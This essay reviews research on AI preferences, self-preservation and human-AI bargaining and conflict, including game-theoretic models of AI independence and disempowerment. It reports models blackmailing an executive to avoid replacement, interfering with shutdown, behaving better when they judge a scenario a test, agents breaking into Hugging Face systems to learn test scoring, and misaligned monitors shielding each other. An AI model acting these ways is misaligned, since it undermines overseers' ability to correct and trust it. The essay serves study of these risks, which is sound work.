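A model may have consistent preferences that don't motivate it to act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes, such as saving lives in various countries, by how much each of seven models preferred them. These rankings predicted 94% of the models' further choices. The researchers then gave each model a writing task and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly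 ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard did improve their writing, and judges preferred those versions 76.8% of the time. The models also wrote worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful.

If a person ranked one country's citizens far above another's but worked no harder to save them, one might call the ranking an opinion rather than a goal, and the same seems reasonable for models. The evidence is better for preferences about a model's own actions. Wang's models had to do the tasks they chose, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports robust correlations between models' stated preferences and where they went in a virtual environment.

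### Will models protect themselves?

Self-preservation is one of the drives that almost any goal would produce, and it also appears throughout human writing. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts questionnaires from 2023 in which models with more approval training expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models objected more to losing the preferences they held most strongly. They add that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

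In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested how models act, not just how they answer questions. They had models manage the email of a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In these runs the replacement would also have pursued a different goal. When the researchers removed that difference, most models attempted blackmail less often, but the rates stayed high. Unless the models doubted their successors, this behavior looks more like an indexical interest in survival than like the behavior of the impartial chess robot.

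The blackmail might also be imitation. A model trained on thousands of stories about a doomed employee and a compromising secret could resort to blackmail because such stories often lead to it. Sornette and colleagues interpret blackmail by models this way. They think it reflects what people do under similar pressure, and they see no need to suppose that the model has alien goals.

Other work by Anthropic, which Williams reviews, gives some support to the link with human text. The researchers used short stories about characters with particular emotions to find patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to those emotions. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed more often. The model used the same patterns for its own part in a conversation, for the user's and for fictional characters, so they aren't evidence that it felt desperate, though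 blackmail could harm its target whether or not it did.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when instructed to allow it, in one case in 97% of runs. The details of the instructions made a large difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recounts that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. This is odd because models are supposed to give the system prompt priority. Neither a firm desire to survive nor a firm habit of obedience should depend on where the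 instruction appears.

A model may also resist shutdown simply because it has a job to finish, as the chess robot would. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) proposes a way to predict such behaviour. It scores goals by importance and harms by severity, using the model's own comparisons among goals and among harms. It predicts that the model will be more likely to take a harmful action when the goal it would protect scores high and the harm scores low. If that is right, a model will accept worse harms to protect a task it considers more important. This is a concern because people will want to give capable AIs important tasks.

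Critics usually object that all these experiments are contrived. The designers of the blackmail scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to save itself. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model plays a game in which picking the number 3 earns the most points but supposedly causes a shutdown. If the model treats this as a puzzle, researchers learn little about how it would behave when the stakes were real. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more broadly that inferring a danger to humanity from resistance to shutdown requires substantial further assumptions that nobody has adequately defended.

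In one version of Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 stated whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it labelled real and 6.5% of those it labelled a test. So contrived scenarios don't always exaggerate the danger, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Still, a model's statements are weak evidence of its beliefs, and the 55.1% rate comes from a situation that almost no model will ever encounter.

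### An incident nobody had staged

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in a *Brief independent investigation* that August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the developers had meant to isolate them from one another. It judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers.

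This fits the worry about approval better than the worry about survival. Training rewards agents for scoring well, in the hope that this will make them good at the work. An agent that cared about its score would have had a reason to break into Hugging Face to learn about the scoring, even if it bore the company no ill will, while an agent that cared about the work or the people who set it would have had little reason to. The company's interests apparently counted for too little to stop most of the agents.

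The incident doesn't show that a high score was the agents' final goal. They may have been trying to do what the test asked and seen knowledge of the scoring as a way to do it. METR also had to infer their motives from records of what they did and wrote. It is also unclear why so many agents joined in. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises the possibility that agents cooperated partly out of regard for each other but leaves the question open. Still, nobody had written this scenario to tempt the agents into a break-in, so the objection that it was contrived is much weaker here than for the blackmail experiments.

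### From current models to much more capable ones

Some of these tendencies change with capability, which gives a little guidance about future systems. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and, at least for questions, fewer circular ones (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). In *Utility Engineering*, larger models disliked coercive power more but were also less willing to have their values changed. If both trends continued, future AIs would be reluctant to use force or accept correction, and it isn't obvious how they would behave when people tried to correct them anyway. The results for GPT-5.4 are a reason not to extrapolate such trends very far.

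Developers can also change the preferences they measure in a model. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell even in scenarios that the training hadn't covered. So later models won't necessarily have the same preferences as today's. But the retraining could have the same weakness as approval training, since a model might learn to give the assembly's answers without adopting its goals.

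Passing a finite number of tests also can't rule out rare bad behaviour. If a model allows shutdown in all of 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that it would resist less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations. That could still mean up to 3,000 cases of resistance in a million such situations. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the situations that matter. A model that can distinguish tests from those situations, as Claude Opus 4 apparently tried to do, could pass every test and act differently elsewhere.

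Today's models also depend on people, who supply their electricity, repair their hardware and decide whether to keep running them, so an AI would have reason to cooperate whether it valued humans or merely needed them. Researchers can tell a model in a test that it no longer depends on anyone, but they can't yet observe a model that is actually independent.

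## What happens when AI no longer needs anything from humans?

Today's AI systems depend on people, but later ones may learn to run power stations, make chips and repair servers themselves. People would then lose the leverage they have from being able to refuse to do this work. Mohseni built a game-theoretic model to work out how long dependence would protect people and what would have to replace it.

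### What would an AI pay for human help?

In the model, humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, and an AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *s* measures how productive resources are when humans use them. Each extra bit of resources is worth less to humans than the one before.

Before AI, humans have the whole unit and *s* is 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.632. AI raises *s*, which lets humans reach the same payoff with a smaller share. If resources become four times as productive, humans break even with a quarter of them, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. Mohseni calls this break-even share *x*<sub>h</sub>.

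The AI's output depends on its capability, *κ*, which is how much it achieves towards its goal per unit of resources, and on its independence, *θ*. If humans get enough to keep their labour and institutions going, the AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*). If they get less, it produces only *θ* times that amount. The AI's payoff is (1 − *α*) times its output plus *α* times the human payoff, where *α* is its degree of alignment.

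An AI that doesn't care about humans at all (*α* = 0), with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.6, produces 60 if it keeps all the resources and works without human help. If it gives humans a quarter of the resources in exchange for their help, it produces 75, so it prefers the deal. An otherwise identical AI with an independence of 0.8 would produce 80 alone, so it would refuse that deal and give humans at most a fifth of the resources.

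In general, the AI gets *κθ* alone and *κ*(1 − *x*) with human help, so it gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. That is the fraction of its output that it owes to humans, and an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to pay more than their help is worth. Humans need more than *x*<sub>h</sub> to be better off than before, so both sides can gain only if *θ* is below 1 − *x*<sub>h</sub>, or 0.75 in this example. (If people needed more than a quarter of the resources just to keep working, that larger share would replace *x*<sub>h</sub> in the formula.)

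Capability has no effect on this threshold. An AI ten times as capable would produce 600 alone and 750 with human help, so it would face the same choice. A very capable AI can be a good partner if it still needs people. An AI that doesn't need them has nothing to gain from paying them, even if it is much less capable.

The threshold also moves in humans' favour as technology improves. If resources become 100 times as productive, humans break even with 1% of them. Trade could then keep humans above their baseline until the AI was 99% independent, provided that 1% of resources was also enough to keep them working. But at full independence, trade fails at any level of productivity, because the AI loses by every unit of resources that humans hold.

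Humans might still threaten an AI that didn't need them. If they could destroy 30 units of output when bargaining failed, a fully independent AI with a capability of 100 would concede up to 30% of the resources, more than the 25% humans need. If its capability rose to 1,000 and the threat stayed at 30 units, it would concede at most 3%. To keep the humans' share from shrinking, the damage they can do has to grow as fast as the AI's capability. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, because the AI would be better off without humans.

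### Who gets the gains?

Even if a deal could leave humans better off than before AI, they may not get that deal. Mohseni predicts the outcome using the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the two sides choose the split that maximises (human gain)<sup>1−*p*</sup> × (AI gain)<sup>*p*</sup>. Each gain is the improvement over that side's disagreement point. The AI's bargaining power, *p*, ranges from 0 to 1 and covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

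The table applies this formula to an AI that is half independent and doesn't care about humans. In this example, resources are four times as productive as before AI, and humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed.

| AI's bargaining power | Humans' share of resources | Humans' payoff (0.632 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
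| Nearly 1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

In every row, the AI would be willing to give humans up to half of the resources, but it can give them less if it is a strong bargainer. In the last two rows, humans accept less than they had before AI because they would get no more by refusing, and might get less. When Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but trade alone produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities.

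If several AIs competed for the same human partners, they would bid up the human share to 1 − *θ*, the point where the winner gains nothing from winning. Humans dealing with half-independent AIs could then get half of the resources, twice what they need to break even. With AIs that were 90% independent, they could get at most a tenth. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other.

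Competition between humans reduces their leverage over an AI. Suppose an AI needs an input that any of several identical groups of people could supply. Each group would rather undercut the others than sell nothing, so the price falls until the winner gets no more than it would have without a deal. This happens even if the AI can't function without the input. To have leverage, people must control something the AI can't get from anyone else, or the suppliers must form a coalition and not undercut each other.

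Even a largely independent AI might still need the owners of advanced chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls the inputs that the AI depends on. Even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare, the elite stays above its baseline until the AI is about 92% independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when the AI is only half independent. But most of this contrast comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If both were the same as for the elite, they would need no alignment at that point either. Still, average human welfare could rise while most people became worse off.

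### When only the AI's care is left

If a fully independent AI has nothing to fear from humans either, they can stay above their baseline only if it gives their welfare some weight. To leave them the break-even share, it must give up *κx*<sub>h</sub> of output, and in return humans get a payoff of 0.632. The AI finds this worthwhile only if *α* × 0.632 is at least (1 − *α*) × *κx*<sub>h</sub>. Rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

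*α* ≥ *κx*<sub>h</sub> / (*κx*<sub>h</sub> + 0.632)

This minimum holds however the two sides bargain, but an AI with all the bargaining power would need to care somewhat more, as the last column shows. Humans again break even with a quarter of the resources.

| AI's capability | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
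| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |

The individual figures depend on the units used to measure the payoffs, but the rise towards 1 doesn't. As the AI becomes more capable, it could do more for its own goal with the same quarter of the resources, so it has to care more about humans to leave that quarter to them.

The rise stops if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability. Suppose capability grows from 10 to 100 while resources in human hands go from four times as productive to forty times. Humans then break even with 0.025 of the resources instead of 0.25, so the AI still gives up 2.5 units of output and the minimum stays at 0.80. The last column stays at 0.87 for a similar reason.

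The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on the premise that, at the break-even share, extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. Mohseni derives the formula but assumes this premise. In calculations where the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with capability, no combination of assumptions required an alignment of 0.9 or more. The premise is plausible because technology can reduce the land and energy a person needs only up to a point, while an open-ended goal can always use more. But it may be false, and an AI that limited resources could satisfy might leave humans alone.

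An AI might also care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as the approval that language models learn to seek. In Mohseni's formula, if an AI has an alignment of 0.975 but its measure of human welfare responds only half as strongly as actual welfare, it acts as if its alignment were 0.95. That is below the minimum alignment for a capability of 100, even though its developers would seem to have met that minimum.

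### Would AIs that care about people last?

An AI that cares about people gives them resources that an indifferent one would keep. If AI systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the indifferent ones will spread unless something holds them back. In Mohseni's model, aligned variants leave humans a share *x*<sub>a</sub> and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants then spread whenever the average penalty, *σq*, is smaller than *x*<sub>a</sub>.

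Suppose that aligned AIs give away 25% of their resources and keep 75%. If monitors catch 60% of the misaligned AIs and take half of what they hold, the misaligned AIs keep 70% on average and gradually die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the misaligned AIs keep 80% on average and take over.

Monitoring is more fragile if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, because misaligned monitors won't report other misaligned AIs. In the example with a 60% detection rate, misaligned AIs then die out if they make up less than one sixth of the population (1 − 0.25/0.30) and take over if they make up more. If aligned AIs gave away only 0.05 instead of 0.25, this tipping point would rise to five sixths, so productivity growth that reduces what AIs give up to support humans would also make aligned AIs easier to protect.

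One very caring AI would not be enough. Each AI that cares about humans would prefer that another AI supported them, so the most caring ones give first and grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources falls short of the required alignment, the human share eventually drops to the break-even point or below.

These results assume that AIs spread according to what they keep. Today, developers instead decide which models to copy, and customers decide which to use. Mohseni counts these decisions as sanctions and acknowledges that guided selection is more like domestication than natural selection. Guided selection protects people as long as developers and customers can tell which systems are aligned and are willing to drop profitable ones that aren't.

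Some of the checking is already automatic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every action AI agents take on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. People could do very little of this checking by hand. The figures don't give *q*, because nobody knows how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

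### Mitochondria and horses

The results above follow mathematically from Mohseni's payoffs and rules. They are a forecast only if we also accept Mohseni's assumptions that, as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and bargain harder, and conflict will harm it less and humans more. In biology, some weaker partners have become unnecessary, while others have remained necessary for a very long time.

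Mitochondria, which supply energy inside human cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Their hosts have kept them for over a billion years, so a large difference in power needn't end a partnership. But mitochondria have lasted because cells still need them. Mohseni's counterexample is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring another way to do their essential work. In cells that kept their mitochondria, most mitochondrial genes have moved into the nucleus, which put the host in control. Humans who survived on similar terms would be useful to AI but would no longer run their own affairs.

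Nearly all complex cells still have mitochondria or something descended from them, and *Monocercomonoides* is a rare exception. Optimists can fairly infer that dependence may last a long time if replacements are hard to find. But nobody was trying to replace mitochondria, whereas AI companies are deliberately building replacements for human labour.

Horses lost their role much faster. After tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Many of the horses alive now are kept because people like riding them or enjoy their company. In Mohseni's terms, care mutualism replaced exchange mutualism, in which the stronger partner gives something in return for what it needs.

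Horses didn't own the farm and had no say in whether the farmer replaced them with a tractor, whereas people own the data centres, write the laws and can see what may be coming. These are large advantages while AI still depends on people. Once it no longer does, people's position becomes more like that of the horses if property and law last only as long as people can enforce them.

### Wages after full automation

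Economists have studied what happens to people who own nothing but their ability to work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of human work, given enough computing power (compute). Compute grows without limit but is always scarce, so using it for one job leaves less for others.

This scarcity keeps wages above zero. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work would take compute that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods, the nurse saves the economy $40 and can earn up to that much. If the wage rose above $40, employers would use compute instead. But as compute grows, wages become a smaller share of total income. Suppose the work of all humans is worth 60 units of output by this measure and compute produces another 40. Labour then gets 60% of income. If compute grows until it produces 6,000 units, labour still gets 60, but that is only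 about 1% of income.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a small group of them withdrew to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, no such move would raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much by staying in the economy with AI. Their wages equal what they add, so they earn at least as much as before. Some workers can still lose, since the result concerns total wages.

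This seems to contradict Mohseni because the two models give humans different disagreement points. Restrepo's workers can always fall back on the old economy, so they keep what they had even when they lose their importance. In Mohseni's model, humans lose some of what they had when bargaining fails, for instance because the AI outbids them for land. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their baseline if nothing could take away their fallback. Restrepo accepts that the argument about the zone fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

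He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and because total income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. This is more reassuring for people who own land than for those who rent it. He also assumes that humans would keep owning these resources, which Mohseni's model leaves open.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain even on the economists' assumptions in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today start from partial automation and might lose from the move to full automation. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies could acquire overwhelming political power, and workers might then stop receiving the full value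 of what they produce. Economic competition sets wages in Restrepo's model, but people with enough power can change the rules of that competition.

### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry from wages to institutions. People deliberately steer governments and economies by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also served people because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms have had to employ people and make things people want.

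If machines did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike doesn't work when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as states that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than states that tax their people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest societies depended on human beings and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. That limit on how badly a society can treat people would disappear.

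They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably on investments or a state income while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford basic needs in an otherwise rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni's baseline separates the two fairly well. By that baseline, people who live comfortably but have no political influence would be better off than before AI, though many of them would disagree.

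The same argument applies even if AI has no goals of its own. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and *α* measures how much those people care about everyone else. So an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still leave most people without leverage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the decline as hard to stop, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or a collapse in spending, any of which might interrupt that progress. People would have to act while institutions still needed them, and it is hard to say how early they would notice their loss of influence.

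### Will humans always have something to offer?

Some economists expect machines to create new jobs for people, as they have in the past. Mohseni accepts that AI could depend on humans indefinitely if new tasks for them kept appearing. But these would have to be tasks that AI couldn't soon learn. In the past, people displaced by machines moved on to more complex work, and an AI with the full range of human abilities could do that work too. Comparative advantage, which makes trade worthwhile even with a less capable partner, guarantees only that humans add something. Humans stay above their baseline only if what they add is worth more to the AI than the share they need.

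Jobs may also survive without giving people leverage. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and doing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. An economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, so computers eventually do every kind of it, though people may keep doing some alongside them. Much supplementary work may stay entirely with humans because it isn't worth the compute. People could then keep familiar jobs for a very long time, but Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

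Another reply is that some work is valuable because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggles are much of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo is sceptical about other cases, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Athletes are harder for him to dismiss, since no amount of computing power makes a machine human.

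Even there, the customers are people. Football fans give human footballers an income, but an AI that doesn't care about football loses nothing if the league closes. Such jobs may matter a great deal to humans, but they give humans leverage over an AI only if it wants something from the players or the fans.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose that humans could offer an advanced AI surprise and creativity as incentives to cooperate. The contemplative essays that some language models write in their free time make it easier to imagine an AI that enjoyed unfamiliar ideas. But for this to work, the AI would have to value human surprises enough to provide for everyone, and be unable to get equally good ones from other AIs. A few interesting humans might also be enough for it, which would leave the rest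 with little to offer.

### How much does AI still depend on people?

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work AI does without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

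Anthropic compiled these figures from its own records, including Slack messages. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that its staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how it framed its questions. That criticism concerns the survey, not the newer index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which might let them check the figures.

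Even if these figures are accurate, they don't mean that Claude has an independence of 0.26, because at level 4 a person still sets the task and supervises the work. If making a chip takes 100 steps and AI can do 99 of them, AI does nearly all the work, but its independence is close to zero once its existing chips wear out.

Removing one bottleneck also tends to expose another. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If review took up 10% of a project and AI did everything else instantly, the project could go no more than ten times as fast. Such bottlenecks can make the remaining human work more valuable. In Restrepo's model, workers whose jobs AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, which disappear when AI learns the last of their tasks. Human leverage might similarly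 stay high until late in automation and then fall quickly, so people could not rely on a gradual decline to warn them.

AI depends on people more heavily outside the laboratory, where they mine metals, run chip factories, build power stations and replace failed hardware. Mohseni thinks that ending this dependence would require both AI that can do all human work and robots that can maintain and extend the computing supply chain. An AI that could do all of Anthropic's research would still need many people elsewhere, though it might help design the robots that replaced them.

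How long this will take is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that human labour would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. The estimate covers only visual tasks. They also expect growth in computing power to become harder to sustain as chips approach physical limits. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks energy and chip shortages are unlikely to slow AI progress, since it sees no flattening so far. But progress in AI research may be a poor guide to how soon AI could do without humans, because factories and power lines take longer to build than software.

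Mohseni recommends tracking AI's dependence on people as well as its capability, by measuring how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people. Anthropic's index measures this dependence only for research at one company.

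## Why might cooperation fail even when both sides would gain from it?

Wars often leave both sides worse off than a deal would have. Both usually know beforehand that fighting will be destructive, so Fearon asks what stops them from agreeing on a deal instead. A side that could gain by fighting might gain more from a bargain, so the prospect of gain doesn't by itself explain war. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. A side may know things about its own strength or resolve that it can't credibly tell the other, or it may be unable to credibly promise that it will keep a deal once it has grown stronger. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

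### Disagreement about who would win

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. At even odds, both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting. But if both feel certain of winning, each holds out for $80, and no split can satisfy them. Even if each side puts its own chance of winning at only 75%, each wants at least $55, and together they want at least $110.

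If the two sides shared what they know, their estimates of who would win a war would move closer together. But each side wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it and keep the advantage of surprise. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this, and revealing its war plans would have made it harder for Japan to win.

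Two sides that agree about the odds can also end up fighting if one doesn't know how much the other would suffer. Suppose an AI and humans each have an even chance of winning one unit of resources. Whoever wins, the fight itself would make the AI lose 0.1. Humans would lose either 0.1 or, if they rely heavily on services that a fight would destroy, 0.4. The AI thinks these equally likely. Humans will concede up to the AI's chance of winning plus their own loss from fighting, so they will certainly accept a demand for 0.6. They will accept a demand for 0.9 only if they would lose 0.4. Otherwise they will fight, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the AI. Demanding 0.9 is therefore worth (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65 to the AI on average, which is more than the certain 0.6, so it runs an even risk of a fight that both sides would rather avoid.

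If humans with little to lose announced that they would fight, the announcement would not be convincing, because humans with a lot to lose would say the same thing. Fearon argues that a signal convinces only if a bluffer would hesitate to send it. Mobilising an army is one example, but such signals can themselves start a war. However, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and predicting any particular war is like predicting a coin toss.

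Goldstein argues that the odds of winning a conflict between humans and AI would be especially hard to estimate. Nobody has fought one before, and the outcome might depend on controlling computer networks instead of territory. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a conflict. Biological weapons might not harm an AI. An AI's strategies come from training and aren't written by people, so people have little insight into what it would do. It may also behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations or decide much faster than a human commander could.

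Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who can't imagine an AI as anything but a docile servant may be certain they would win. Fearon would class both as limits on rationality, which sharing information wouldn't necessarily remove. AIs that learned to reason from human writing may differ from people less than Goldstein expects, but that wouldn't correct human overconfidence. An AI that fears being halted also has a reason to hide its capabilities, which makes them harder to assess.

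### Promises that a growing power cannot make

Now suppose both sides know the odds but expect them to change. Humans and an AI will divide one unit of resources this year and another next year. Humans would win a fight this year with probability 0.7, but next year with probability 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 units in a fight, and whoever wins this year keeps both years' resources.

Humans can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI can offer them all of this year's unit, but next year it can push them down to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, for a total of 1.1. So they attack even if the AI offers them the whole unit today.

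Both sides would have done better if humans had received 0.7 each year, with humans getting 1.4 in total instead of 1.3 and the AI getting 0.6 instead of 0.5. The AI would agree to this now, but humans know that it could demand 0.9 next year. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, so humans could choose to fight even if they didn't doubt the AI's motives or expect it to attack them.

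The size of the shift matters. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting could give them 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and they would have no reason to attack. Goldstein expects larger and faster shifts with AI. More data and computing power have steadily improved AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs that improve other AIs could speed up progress. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to handle gradual shifts by bargaining, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous.

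Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would humans who let an AI improve itself. An off-switch also seems hard to divide. Fearon accepts that a dispute over something indivisible, such as a throne, could cause a war, but thinks payments or other concessions usually make compromise possible. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. That seems true of the off-switch, because humans could promise an AI resources for accepting one and then stop providing them once it had accepted.

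An advantage from striking first can create a similar problem. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, but whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. After subtracting 0.1 for the losses from fighting, each can expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of one unit gives both sides that much. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars between states by themselves, though they leave less room for a deal. They might matter more between humans and AI if attacks on computer systems take effect before anyone can respond.

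Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have coordinated on obvious limits, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. But an AI may have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

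Fearon worries less about games like this one, because two parties who both want restraint can talk. Humans and an AI could talk too, but they would need to find limits that protect something on each side. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested publishing price lists for military actions. A list might pair each human city with a computing cluster.

### Halting a transition that could benefit both

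Mohseni shows that humans could face the same commitment problem without any war. In a two-period version of his model, humans and an AI first reach an agreement. Humans can then either keep that agreement in place by halting the transition to more capable and independent AI, or let the transition continue and bargain again later.

An AI that doesn't care about humans might start with a capability of 2 and an independence of 0.2, when resources are three times as productive as before AI. With the other values in Mohseni's example, bargaining gives humans about 0.62 of the resources. If they continue, the AI's capability rises to 100 and resources become ten times as productive. If the AI also becomes 90% independent and gains nearly all the bargaining power, it will leave humans only the 0.05 of resources that they need to keep working.

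| Outcome | Humans' share | Humans' payoff (0.632 before AI) | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans halt | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| They continue without a promise | 0.05 | 0.39 | 95 |
| They continue and the AI keeps a promise of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 75 |

Humans halt because their payoff is 0.84 if they halt and 0.39 if they continue. If the AI had promised them more than about 0.19 of the resources and kept its promise, both sides would have been better off than under halting, but the AI would have gained by breaking it. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit itself in the first period to keeping such a promise, humans would never halt when continuing could benefit both.

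An AI that cares enough about humans doesn't need to make a promise, but it has to care a great deal. Mohseni tested 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When alignment was 0, humans halted a transition in 65% of these combinations even though it could have benefited both sides. The figure rose to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, because the more caring AI gave humans such a good first agreement that they had more to lose by continuing. It fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

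These percentages describe the grid and aren't forecasts. The humans in Mohseni's model also know what terms they will get later and can act together to stop the transition. Real companies and governments might continue the transition because each hoped to profit from the AI, even if humans as a whole would be better off stopping.

### When would an AI choose to confront humans?

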